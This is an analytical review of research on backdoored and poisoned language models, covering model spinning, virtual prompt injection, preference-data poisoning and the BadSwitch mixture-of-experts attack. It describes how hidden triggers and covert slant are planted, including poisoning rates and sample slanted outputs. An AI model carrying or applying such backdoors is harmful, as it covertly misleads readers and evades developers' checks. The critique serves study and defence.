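With positive slant, the summary became "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa." With negative slant, the summary included the same escape and the detail that it came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". Both facts are in the article, but a reader would easily conclude that it was the same lion, or at least the same park. The negative summary is better propaganda because its slant comes from the choice of a true detail.

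The insulting version, "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa," scored 56.2 on ROUGE-1, while the untampered model's summary scored 47.6. If hyphenated parts and possessive endings count as separate words, the human-written summary has 20 words. The insulting version has 12, of which 9 match, so its combined score is 2 × 9 / (12 + 20) = 0.56. The untampered summary has 22, of which 10 match, so its score is 2 × 10 / (22 + 20) = 0.48. It repeated "South Africa" and wrongly put the park in a north-eastern province. The insulting version scored higher because it was shorter, even though "lazy" added an unmatched word.

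These examples are odd from an attacker's point of view, because the trigger doesn't appear in any of the lion summaries and the flattery goes to the lion. The classifier scores overall mood, so the method rewards any cheerful text when the trigger is present. If the trigger were a politician's name, the model could score well by praising the politician or by making a pleasant remark about the weather.

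Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's first paper on the method, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), gives more pairs of summaries from the same model, without and with the trigger. One pair summarises an article about floods in central Europe that reports at least 13 deaths. The summary without the trigger describes the evacuation of about 1,000 people from a Bavarian town, while the one with the trigger describes the rescue of four farmers, a detail from the article.

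Another pair of summaries was about the tyre company Michelin buying a business in Scotland. The price was "an undisclosed sum" in the summary generated without the trigger and £1.5bn in the one generated with it, which also said Michelin was aiming to raise annual sales by 20%. The two statements about the price can't both be right, so a method designed to change only tone had also changed a fact.

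### Other collections and other triggers

Positive slant worked less evenly outside XSum. These are the percentages of positive summaries on four other collections:

| Collection | Untampered model | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 52.3 | 50.7 | 75.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.7 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Newsroom (news from 38 publishers) | 48.9 | 48.4 | 51.3 |
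| BIGPATENT (US patents) | 83.6 | 44.3 | 91.7 |

On Newsroom, the attack mostly failed. It raised positivity by about 2.5 points, a tenth of the gain on XSum, and lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.7 points, a larger drop than on XSum. The paper doesn't explain why, but subject matter can't be the whole reason, since both datasets consist of news articles.

On BIGPATENT, the attack changed summaries of patents without the trigger more than summaries of patents with it. Patents describe inventions as useful, and 83.6% of the untampered model's summaries were already positive, which left little room for an increase. The trigger raised that share by 8.1 points, while the share for patents without the trigger fell by 39.3 points. The drop probably comes from the safeguard that pushes the model toward negative summaries of ordinary articles, which had little effect on XSum because most summaries there were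 already negative. ROUGE-1 for ordinary patents changed by only 0.7 points, so it would not have revealed the drop. Comparing the tampered model's summaries with and without the trigger would show an effect of 47 points, but most of that gap comes from the drop on ordinary patents.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained summarisers with 15 other triggers: common and rare words, common and rare word pairs, and made-up names such as "Marsha Mellow". The gains ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". Neither fame nor rarity explains the spread, since "Mozilla" and "Studebaker" are both rare single words in the collection, yet the gain for "Studebaker" was only 9.0 points.

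The gains fall into two groups. Seven triggers gained 26.8 to 29.5 points and lost 2.0 to 2.4 points of ROUGE-1, while seven others gained 8.4 to 11.3 and lost 0.8 or 0.9. Only "Sal Manilla" fell between the groups, with a gain of 21.6 and a loss of 1.5. The split seems to come more from training runs reaching different compromises between summarising and slanting than from the names themselves. The paper reports one result per trigger, so repeated runs might well have moved some names from one group to the other.

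One experiment with longer training supports this. With "Twitter" as the trigger, 69% of summaries were positive after 200,000 training steps. After 300,000 steps, the summaries were closer to the human-written ones, but only 49% were positive. An attacker who trains longer to hide the damage therefore loses most of the slant.

### Free text and translation

The highest scores came from text continuation with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After training on news articles, the untampered model wrote positive text 48.3% of the time, while the tampered model did so 94.4% of the time when given the trigger. Perplexity on news articles rose from 26.3 to 29.4. In a second attack, which used a different sentiment classifier, the share of positive text rose from 39.6% to 97.1%.

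The two printed samples are much less impressive, and neither would pass as competent propaganda. In one, which continues the lion story, South Africa's president calls the killing "horrific" and has "fantastic protection measures". The lion's excellent health has helped other lions recover from "an epidemic of subletting", and the president finds it fantastic that there is a "fantastic opportunity" to give people information. The other sample, about a Scottish town, uses "fantastic" four times and includes the phrase "Clyde-owned Clyde River".

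A model can still predict real news articles fairly well, which keeps its perplexity low, even when its own writing is bad. The word "fantastic" would raise the sentiment score because it is typical of positive Yelp reviews. Neither metric would detect nonsense such as the epidemic of subletting. Small GPT-2 models also ramble when nobody has tampered with them, and the paper prints no untampered sample for comparison, so the attack may not have caused all of the nonsense.

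GPT-2 also became less positive when the trigger was absent, by 13.5 points in the main experiment and 7.1 in the other, which is a milder form of the patent problem.

Summaries probably came out better than continued text because a summariser has an article to follow and a limit of about sixty tokens. A model that continues a text has more freedom to drift toward whatever raises the score.

In translation, the attack slanted the output strongly but also greatly reduced accuracy. The share of outputs with the chosen sentiment rose by 22.4 points for German-to-English translation and 13.6 points for Russian-to-English. BLEU, a word-overlap score similar to ROUGE, fell from 39.4 to 32.1 for German and from 29.7 to 25.2 for Russian. One translated sentence contained the phrase "disgraced lion". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the drop in accuracy to the short texts, in which changing a single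 word can alter the meaning. They also had to insert the trigger at random, because they couldn't swap the same name in both languages. Fewer than half of the translation models' word pieces were in the classifier's vocabulary, so part of each sentence never reached the classifier.

### Why spinning fails on some articles

Even in the main experiment, about a third of the triggered summaries weren't positive. One reason is that the slant is stronger when the trigger appears in some places than in others, and the attacker can't control where a journalist puts a name.

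Other articles have no summary that is both positive and coherent. VentureBeat's *Propaganda as a service may be on the horizon*, a news report on the research, gives an example of what can happen when a model produces a positive summary anyway. In the input, guards had shot dead 17 inmates after a mass breakout from a prison in Papua New Guinea. In the output, police had saved the lives of more than 50 escaped prisoners. This goes beyond ordinary spin, and anyone who has seen the original story would notice.

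The attack is therefore weakest when the news about a client is terrible, which is when an attacker might need it most. The model can slant a summary of mixed news by selecting the more favorable facts, but when the news is terrible, it can either leave the summary unslanted or write something false. The first paper mentions that the model can also fail by stringing together positive words unrelated to the article.

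### How much slant other models inherit

Most developers who build a summariser start by downloading a model or dataset that somebody else made. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways the slant might be passed on, using positive sentiment as the slant and the XSum dataset in every test.

To build the poisoned dataset, they inserted the trigger into the training articles and had a tampered summariser summarise them. They added the 79,960 summaries that scored well on both tone and ROUGE to the 204,045 original examples. The tampered model thus supplied the slanted examples that the attacker couldn't write. A model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries to 53.7% of triggered articles, a gain of 12.5 points, which is about half the tampered model's gain. The poisoning rate was 28%, far above the 1% or less that was enough in several of the attacks described earlier. The experiment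 doesn't show how little poisoned data would have worked.

In the other two routes, the victim downloads a tampered model. In one, it is a general pre-trained model that the victim turns into a summariser. The attacker did not know the victim's data and had trained on a different news collection. The gain was 6.4 points, and ROUGE-1 on triggered articles fell by 3.6, a poor trade-off for the attacker. In the other, it is a finished summariser that the victim trains further on clean examples. After 50,000 steps, 3.6 of the original 24.1 points remained.

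The remaining slant of 3.6 points is probably real, since with 11,332 test articles, the choice of articles could account for a difference of only about 1.3 points. A second training run might have given a different figure, though. A slant of 3.6 points would mean about 36 extra positive summaries in every 1,000 articles that mention the subject, which no individual reader could detect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left the effect on readers to future user studies.

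### Larger models

All of these models are tiny by current standards. The largest was BART-large, with 406 million parameters. The attack on it raised positive summaries by 19.8 points and lowered ROUGE-1 from 45.1 to 42.9. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected bigger models to give better results, but their comparison only partly supports this. The larger model's slanted summaries had higher ROUGE scores than the smaller model's, but the slant was weaker and ROUGE fell by more.

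Later researchers mostly used other methods to slant a model's output. Spinning had been necessary because examples of slanted text were scarce, but that shortage largely disappeared once general assistants could write them on request. In virtual prompt injection, a capable model writes the slanted answers and the attacker trains another model on them, without using a classifier.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks of this later kind in more than 1,000 evaluations. None was model spinning, and the models answered questions instead of summarising articles. Most of the tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open assistant model, and some used the 13-billion-parameter version. The smaller version has about 50 times as many parameters as BART-base. The subjects were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Another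 language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1.

The untampered 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.13, so its responses were already mostly positive. Attempts to make them more positive lowered the average to 0.10 at best. Attempts to make them negative had a much larger effect. Virtual prompt injection, the strongest method overall, raised the average to 0.37 in one form and 0.48 in another. The BBC summariser had shown the larger gain for positive slant because news is negative to begin with. An assistant trained to be agreeable starts out positive, so an attacker has far more room to make its responses negative.

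The tampered models largely kept their general ability, as the summarisers had. The untampered model answered 46% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and most of the tampered versions stayed within 5 points of that. But MMLU scores only whether a model picks the right option, so it is even less likely than ROUGE to reveal a slant. Das and colleagues also trained some models entirely on slanted examples, which a company could do when building its own model but an outsider poisoning somebody else's dataset could not.

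## Can an assistant be trained to write negatively about one chosen subject?

In 2023, Yan and colleagues made a small assistant write negatively in 72% of its answers about OpenAI, up from 6%, by including 520 slanted examples among the roughly 52,000 in its training data. This was the first experiment on virtual prompt injection. The assistant, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, is long out of date, but researchers have since planted the same kind of slant in much larger models. Unlike model spinning, the attack doesn't require control of the training process.

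### How the instruction disappears

The attacker starts with ordinary requests about a topic, such as "Explain Mayor Calder's record on flooding." To each request, the attacker adds an instruction to be subtly negative about her, then has a capable language model answer it. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the request and the answer. A developer who looked through the dataset would find a normal question with a rather negative answer.

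The pairs all involve Calder, so a model trained on a few hundred of them learns to write negatively about Calder. It ends up with the two behaviours in the definition given earlier, although the topic and direction of the slant are not stated in any training example.

Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the requests and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, to write the slanted answers. They tested the trained model on 200 new requests per topic, worded differently from the training requests. ChatGPT scored each answer's attitude to the topic from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative, whether the answer was mildly or strongly critical.

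### What happened to Alpaca

The table gives the percentage of negative answers. "Told openly" means that the instruction to be negative was in the request itself.

| Topic | Untampered Alpaca | Untampered Alpaca, told openly | Backdoored Alpaca | text-davinci-003, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

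The backdoor made Alpaca more negative than explicitly asking it to be negative did. Alpaca was not very good at following instructions, and the poisoned examples showed it how a better model would respond to that request. On every topic, the backdoored Alpaca's negativity score was within 5 points of that of the model that wrote the examples.

Abortion was the hardest topic to slant. Yan and colleagues suggest that Alpaca had already been trained on so much writing about abortion that a few hundred examples could not override it, whereas OpenAI was a newer subject. But text-davinci-003 wrote negatively about abortion only 34% of the time when told to. If the slanted training answers were negative about as rarely, Alpaca could hardly have learned to be much more negative from them, whatever its earlier training.

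When Yan and colleagues added the same requests to the training data with ordinary answers, the share of negative answers hardly changed, so extra practice on the topic did not cause the slant. They also tried AutoPoison, an existing method that attaches the hidden instruction to randomly chosen requests instead of requests about the topic. It produced negative answers 10.5% of the time for Biden, 34.5% for OpenAI and 22% for abortion. Most random requests have nothing to do with Biden, so the instruction has little effect on their answers.

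Training the assistant to write negatively about Biden took very few examples. With 26 examples, 26% of the answers were negative, and with 52, about 40% were. Doubling the number from 520 to 1,040 did not increase the share. Some test requests, such as one asking which president Biden served under as vice president, leave no sensible opening for criticism, so the highest possible share was probably well below 100%.

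The number of ordinary examples about Biden in the training data also mattered. Alpaca's original data had only seven requests that mentioned him. In a run with about 260 slanted examples, 44.5% of the answers were negative. Adding an equal number of ordinary Biden examples cut this to 21.5%, and adding twice as many cut it to 13%. An attack is therefore easier on a subject that the rest of the fine-tuning data barely covers, such as a small-town mayor.

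### What the slanted answers look like

One test prompt was a request for an overview of Biden's stance on preventing gun violence. The untampered Alpaca described him as a strong supporter of prevention and listed his proposals. The negatively slanted model listed much the same policies, but added that "many critics argue that these measures are not enough", without naming any critics, and that Biden had not done enough himself. A reader would have to know the subject or see both answers to notice anything wrong.

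Yan and colleagues judged from reading such answers that people would find the bias hard to spot without outside sources, but they did not test this on readers. The examples printed in the paper are also more polished than most. GPT-4 rated the quality of every answer from 1 to 10. The two printed answers from the model slanted against Biden scored 7 and 8, but that model averaged 5.3 on requests about him, down from 7.3 for the untampered Alpaca. The average fell from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion.

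In the Biden experiment, the quality rating on general requests hardly changed, going from 5.1 to 5.0. The loss on triggered requests seems to come from the slant itself rather than from damage done by the tampering, because text-davinci-003 lost about as much when openly told to be negative about Biden, falling from 7.8 to 5.7. A developer who tracked quality by topic might notice a two-point drop, but would miss it by looking only at the overall average.

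The quality rating also does not measure factual accuracy. When asked whether OpenAI had been involved in anything controversial, the untampered Alpaca produced the false claim that the company had released a robot called GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 rated that answer an 8.

### Whether the slant stays on its subject

An assistant that disparaged every politician would attract attention, so Yan and colleagues tested each backdoored model on nine other topics, some close to the target and some distant. They call these contrast topics. These are some of the closest ones, with the percentage of negative answers:

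| Target of the backdoor | Contrast topic | Untampered | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | 7.3 | 10.2 |

DeepMind's 5.3-point rise was the largest on any of the 27 contrast topics. With about 200 answers per model, the 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly 5.5 points, so the rise could be due to chance. However, Yan and colleagues found that topics more similar to the target tended to shift slightly more, as one would expect if the model had learned the target topic somewhat imprecisely.

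A model can also learn to recognise a subject without the name. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing ways of finding triggers, and trained some of them to be negative about one famous person. In their example, a request about wind power gets a normal answer, but a request to explain what a "gigafactory" is and why Tesla relies on them gets an answer that calls the factories symbols of the owner's "erratic management style", even though the request never names the owner. Replacing one name with another can help to expose a backdoor tied to a name, but it would not have worked on that request.

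### Larger and newer models

Alpaca also came in bigger versions. Yan and colleagues poisoned four sizes using LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. The figures show how many points the share of negative answers rose above that of an untampered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
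| 7 billion | 31.5 | 58.0 | 3.5 |
| 13 billion | 34.0 | 52.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 billion | 38.0 | 60.5 | 9.5 |
| 65 billion | 40.0 | 67.0 | 12.5 |

The largest model learned the most slant on every topic, although slant didn't rise steadily with size. At 7 billion parameters, LoRA produced much less slant than full fine-tuning, especially on abortion, where the rise was 3.5 points instead of 22. With full fine-tuning, Yan and colleagues found little difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, after which 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean version.

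In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) simulated an accident rather than an attack. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on news articles without noticing that they lean one way. The researchers mixed between 25 and 100 answers about Biden, written by Claude 3 in the style of a Fox News personality, into training sets of 5,000 examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ended up close to the top of the paper's bias scale, and GPT-3.5 also became clearly biased. GPT-4o mini has no score because OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned model.

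They then repeated the test on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more of the slant on average, though the trend was statistically significant only after the fourth and fifth passes through the data. In Google's Gemma 2 series, however, the larger versions learned less, possibly because the smallest version was unusually easy to slant.

These experiments are weaker evidence for a backdoor than the work on Alpaca. The rest of the training data consisted of passages from books, with no examples of balanced answers about other politicians, and every test question was about Biden. Bowen and colleagues show that capable models learn a slant easily, but they don't show whether the slant would have been limited to Biden.

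Hughes and colleagues built a collection of backdoored models that fills some of that gap. The models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters. For backdoors that target a specific person, the training data pairs negative text about the target with neutral text on matched requests that do not concern the target. A judge scores only answers that discuss the target and counts only negativity aimed at that person. Hughes and colleagues report that the backdoors in the collection have high success rates and cause almost no loss on ordinary tasks, although some models' scores on a truthfulness test changed a lot. Most of the models had a poisoning rate of 10%, which is generous to the attacker.

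### When the attacker builds the model

In their 2026 study, Das and colleagues gave the attacker even more control. Their attacker is the company or person who fine-tunes the model and offers it for download, and so can use any poisoning rate. They tested rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

Das and colleagues also compared semantic triggers with fixed words. Three of the five attacks respond to the topic alone. The other two also need particular words in the request, such as "truck" or "honestly". The averages below cover three topics and all four poisoning rates. Each attack has two figures because they trained it once on slanted answers alone and once on ordinary answers with slanted text added at the end.

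| Attack | Trigger | Source of the training answers | Mean negativity (untampered: 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.37 and 0.48 |
| Preference training | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.29 and 0.26 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.21 and 0.21 |
| EmbedX | Topic and fixed word | Llama 2 | 0.22 and 0.21 |
| Composite backdoor | Topic and several fixed words | Llama 2 | 0.21 and 0.17 |

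Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally more effective at producing negative slant. They suggest that training on a fixed trigger word changes only the parts of the model that process that word, while training on a trigger topic changes the model more broadly. The results in the table provide little support for this explanation. Virtual prompt injection was the only attack trained on text written by GPT-4, and Das and colleagues themselves think this is why it did best. Among the attacks that used Llama 2's own text, plain fine-tuning on a topic did no better on average than EmbedX.

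The average for plain fine-tuning also combines very different results. At poisoning rates up to 50%, scores stayed between 0.11 and 0.17, close to the untampered model's. At 100%, they rose to about 0.45 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. But with no ordinary examples in the training set to confine the slant to one subject, the model may have become more negative about everything. Scores on the MMLU exam would not show whether this happened, and Das and colleagues did not report a false activation rate.

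Before Das and colleagues applied any defences, preference training produced the highest single score, 0.61 for Biden at a poisoning rate of 5%. That model answered only 21% of the exam questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Whatever made the model so negative had also ruined its general performance, so nobody would choose to download it.

Virtual prompt injection gained little from the model builder's extra power. The first version scored 0.45 on Biden at a rate of 5% and 0.44 at 100%. This fits the earlier finding on Alpaca, where the effect levelled off at 1%.

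### Why praise looked harder to plant

The same five attacks barely made the model more positive, lowering its score from 0.13 to 0.10 at best. Preference training made it slightly more negative, with an average score of 0.15. Das and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 entirely on slanted answers. Negative training raised its score on OpenAI from 0.12 to 0.56, while positive training left it between 0.11 and 0.12.

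Part of this comes from how negativity was measured. The judge, GPT-5 nano, scored it from 0 to 10, and Das and colleagues divided the result by 10. Zero meant "no negativity", and the instructions listed positive and supportive text under that score. A neutral description of Biden's career and a glowing one would therefore both score about 0, so an attack that turned every neutral answer into a glowing one might not change the average at all. The judge's instructions also leave out the topic, so an answer that describes the medical risks of abortion may score as negative whatever its attitude toward abortion.

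Yan and colleagues counted positive answers separately, which makes their results more useful here. They too found that positive slant was the smaller effect, and they attribute this to the limited room for an increase, since more than 80% of Alpaca's answers about Biden and OpenAI were already positive. The next table adjusts for this by giving the "share converted", which is the net gain divided by the percentage of answers that did not already have the chosen tone.

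| Topic | Positive answers, before and after | Share converted | Negative answers, before and after | Share converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 82.5% → 93.0% | 60% | 0.0% → 44.5% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 82.0% → 97.0% | 83% | 6.0% → 72.0% | 70% |
| Abortion | 35.5% → 73.0% | 58% | 10.0% → 32.0% | 24% |

By this measure, positive slant did better on all three topics, but the comparison somewhat favours it. All of Alpaca's non-positive answers about Biden were neutral, so a small shift was enough to make them count as positive, while a favourable answer has to move past neutral to count as negative.

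Abortion is the fairest test because it was the only topic where the untampered model started near the middle, with more than half of its answers neutral and able to shift either way. Positive slant gained 37.5 points there and negative slant 22, so the asymmetry was reversed. Text-davinci-003 leaned the same way. When told to write positively about abortion, it did so 83.5% of the time, but when told to write negatively, it did so only 34% of the time. Alpaca may have inherited this difference from text-davinci-003's answers.

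Das and colleagues offer a second explanation, that positive answers are intrinsically harder to learn. They measured how well the untampered Llama 2 predicted the slanted training answers. On every topic, the positive answers had a higher perplexity (were less predictable) than the negative ones. On Biden, for example, the scores were 7.24 for positive answers and 5.39 for negative ones. The researchers take this to mean that training has to change the model more to produce positive answers.

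I would expect the reverse of a model that already leans positive, and the two explanations sit awkwardly together.

A model that favours a subject should find praise of it more predictable than criticism. Perplexity also fails to predict which topics were easy to slant. The negative answers about OpenAI had a perplexity of 6.03, the highest of the three negative sets, yet virtual prompt injection worked best on OpenAI when Das and colleagues trained on slanted answers alone. Three topics are too few to rule out favouritism, but the lack of room and a scale that cannot register praise are likelier causes.

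### Slant through preference data

Many developers also train assistants on preference data, which is pairs of answers to the same request with the better one labeled. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the labels. The assistant then writes several answers to each request, and developers train it on the ones the reward model scores highest.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, poisoned this process for an 11-billion-parameter model. They added pairs that rewarded favourable or unfavourable mentions of a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, and these pairs made up between 1% and 5% of the data. This is trigger-free poisoning rather than a backdoor. When the attack succeeded, the model brought up the subject even in response to unrelated requests.

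Each of the 24 attacks combined one of six subjects, a positive or negative slant, and one of two datasets. Eighteen met the paper's standard for success. This time, it was easier to train the assistant to praise a subject than to criticise it. After three rounds of training, ten of the twelve positive attacks produced a favourable mention in at least 95% of answers. No negative attack came close to that, and five stayed at 3% or below.

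The reward model's starting preferences explain some of the difference. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, an unpoisoned reward model preferred a reply that praised the subject to the original good reply 30.5% of the time, but preferred a reply that disparaged the subject only 13.9% of the time. On the other dataset, taken from Reddit, the unpoisoned reward model slightly favoured the disparaging replies. Three of the five clear failures were still negative attacks on that dataset, so something else must have caused them.

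The contrast with the preference training in the 2026 study is easier to explain. Das and colleagues marked a positive answer as better than the model's usual answer, but the usual answer was already friendly, so the pair gave the model little to learn from. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted favourable mentions of subjects that would rarely have come up otherwise, so their attacks could raise the count a lot. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a similarly low starting point in GPT-4.1 and other recent models, which almost never named subjects such as Ronald Reagan as favourites until poisoned training made many of them do so.

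Whether a positive or negative slant is easier to plant thus seems to depend on how the model described the subject before the attack and on what the researchers count. An assistant that already describes a president warmly can become much more hostile but not much warmer. One that has no information about Mayor Calder will probably describe her neutrally, which leaves room for both flattery and abuse. All of these experiments used well-known subjects.

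## Can a hidden trigger change the sentiment of creative text or swap facts in a summary?

In 2025, Xin Zhao, Xiaojun Chen and colleagues trained a summariser that put a wrong person, place, number or opinion into 60% of its summaries when the input contained a trigger. They presented the attack, BadSwitch, in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They also report a 93.6% success rate at "altering sentiment in creative writing". The summary result is some evidence that a trigger can make a model swap facts. The creative-writing result is much weaker evidence about tone, because the attacker's output was always the sentence "You are wrong!"

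BadSwitch's trigger is text that someone has to insert into the input. It has no semantic trigger, so an ordinary news story about Mayor Calder would not set it off.

### Models made of experts

BadSwitch works only on mixture-of-experts models. Most language models use all of their main layers in full for every word piece. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of those layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word piece. Because the other experts aren't used, the model takes little computation to run for its size. QwenMoE, one of the three models in the paper, has 14.3 billion parameters but uses only 2.7 billion of them at a time.

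Let $u$ be the list of numbers that represents a word piece when it reaches a layer with $N$ experts. The router gives each expert $i$ a score $h_i(u)$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i(u) = \frac{e^{h_i(u)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(u)}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(u)\,E_i(u)$$

Here $E_i(u)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $T$ is the set of the $K$ experts with the highest weights. With three experts and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If $K$ is 1, only the expert with the weight of 0.67 processes that word piece.

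Nobody assigns the experts their roles. They specialise during training, as the router learns to send certain kinds of input to certain experts.

Zhao and colleagues ran both the summary and creative-writing tests on Switch Transformer, a Google model from 2021. The version they used has 12 blocks, six that process the input and six that produce the output. Each block has eight experts, and the router picks one of them.

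### Tying the trigger to a few experts

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples and recorded the size and direction of the parameter changes that each example produced in each expert. In some experts, the changes for triggered examples soon settled down, while those for clean examples kept fluctuating. The researchers attribute this to the trigger being a conspicuous, regular pattern, which an expert can easily learn.

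In each block of Switch Transformer, they selected the three experts whose changes differed most between triggered and clean examples. They then trained the model again, letting triggered inputs use only those three experts and clean inputs use all eight. A word piece in a clean input can take 8⁶ (262,144) routes through the six input blocks, compared with 3⁶ (729) in a triggered input. They hoped the model would learn the attacker's behaviour on those few routes and keep its normal behaviour everywhere else.

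During training, the attacker knows which examples contain the trigger and can enforce this rule. The paper describes a trained model that sends an input to the selected experts if "a trigger is detected", but doesn't specify whether the router has learned to do this or extra code does it. If it takes extra code, the attacker must get the victim to run altered software as well as the altered parameters.

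Other research supports the idea that routing can carry a backdoor. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers froze all the experts in OLMoE and retrained only the router on poisoned data. The attacker's behaviour appeared on about 99.8% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs held up. Switching off the expert most associated with the trigger in each layer reduced that rate. *BadMoE* instead describes an attack that alters an expert the model rarely uses, so that it takes over when the trigger appears. That paper came out in April 2025, six months before BadSwitch, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the first attack of its kind.

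It is doubtful that BadSwitch owes its success to the choice of experts. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, where the attacker wanted every triggered sentence labelled positive. The attack succeeded 90.4% of the time with the three selected experts per block, compared with 53.4% and 42.0% for two randomly chosen sets of experts. But it also succeeded 87.0% of the time with all eight experts available, when triggered inputs followed no special route. With about 400 triggered sentences in the test, the 3.4-point difference between selecting experts and using all eight could easily be chance. Clean accuracy was also higher with all eight, at 88.9% instead of 86.8%.

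Results also varied a lot within a single training run. The paper's default settings appear in three comparisons on SST-2, with success rates of 90.4%, 78.4% and 69.9%. Those figures match the results after the first, sixth and fifth of ten passes through the training data, and 90.4% is the highest of the ten.

### The results on free text

Besides the summary and creative-writing tests, Zhao and colleagues trained a backdoor that makes the model repeat the user's prompt, as a simple example of leaking private data. CNN/DailyMail is a collection of news articles with summaries, and C4 is a huge collection of web pages.

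| Test | Text | What the attacker wanted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in summaries | CNN/DailyMail | A wrong person, place, number or opinion | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| Sentiment in creative writing | C4 | "You are wrong!" | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Leaking private data | C4 | A copy of the user's prompt | 100.0% | 90.2% |

The examples of changed facts are "America" to "Germany", "5" to "3" and "positive" to "negative". A single success rate of 60% covers all four kinds of error, so readers can't tell whether numbers were easier to change than names.

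### Why "You are wrong!" is not a change of tone

To change the sentiment of a story, a model would have to write a different story. Asked for a cheerful tale about a lighthouse keeper, for example, it might have the lamp fail and the ship sink. "You are wrong!" is rude, but it is the same sentence whatever the request, so a model can learn to produce it without learning anything about mood. C4 also comes from a general crawl of the web rather than a collection of creative writing, and the one passage from it printed in the paper is about a medical study of pregnant women.

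The test also adds very little, because it nearly repeats another experiment in the same paper. In their basic test of text generation, Zhao and colleagues used the same model and web text, and trained the model to put "You are stupid!" in front of its output. That attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. The creative writing test changed one word of the insult and the name of the task.

The same insult was harder to plant in larger models. BadSwitch succeeded 83.2% of the time on DeepSeekMoE, which has 16.4 billion parameters, and 52.9% of the time on QwenMoE. Ordinary data poisoning with a made-up trigger word succeeded 81.8% of the time on QwenMoE, so the special routing was no advantage there.

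Model spinning remains better evidence that a trigger can change the tone of free text, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov scored the sentiment of what GPT-2 wrote. The tone changed, although the writing was poor.

### What "97.5% clean accuracy" could mean

Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they counted accuracy on free text, which has no single correct version to check against.

They may have compared each output with a human-written one, but good summaries of the same article vary too much for a model to match the human version 97.5% of the time. Alternatively, they may have counted an output as accurate if it lacked the attacker's text. An untampered model should then score close to 100%, since it would almost never call the user stupid by chance. Yet the untampered Switch Transformer scored 93.0% on C4 and 89.5% on ELI5, a collection of questions with long explanatory answers. The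 tampered version scored higher on ELI5, at 100%.

The 97.5% figure also cannot be the share of summaries without factual errors. On the October 2026 leaderboard that Hobbs and Hinson cite, the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported claims to at least 6.5% of their summaries, and a small model from 2021 would not do better. The figure most likely comes from an automatic check that looked for particular wrong words, but that is a guess.

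The 60% success rate has the same problem, because untampered summarisers also get names and numbers wrong and the paper doesn't report how often one did so on the triggered articles. If the researchers counted only a wrong word chosen in advance, such as "Germany", an untampered model would almost never produce it, and the backdoor would account for nearly all of the 60%. If they counted any wrong name or number, the backdoor might account for much less.

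Clean performance looks worse when measured by perplexity. On C4, the untampered Switch Transformer had a perplexity of 2.11. Ordinary data poisoning raised it to 2.84, but BadSwitch raised it to 23.78. In the creative-writing test, on the same kind of text, the tampered model's perplexity without the trigger was 22.87, so a model with "100% clean accuracy" predicted ordinary web text far worse than before the attack. A perplexity of 2.11 is implausibly low for normal next-word prediction on web pages, which suggests that the researchers calculated it in some unusual way. The elevenfold rise still needs an explanation, and Zhao and colleagues attribute it to Switch Transformer's design. The rise was much smaller on QwenMoE, from 8.45 to 10.20.

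For the summary test, perplexity was 9.39 without the trigger and 13.31 with it. There is no untampered figure for comparison.

### How large the tests were

According to the paper's appendix, each test used 800 examples, half of them triggered. With 400 triggered summaries, a success rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

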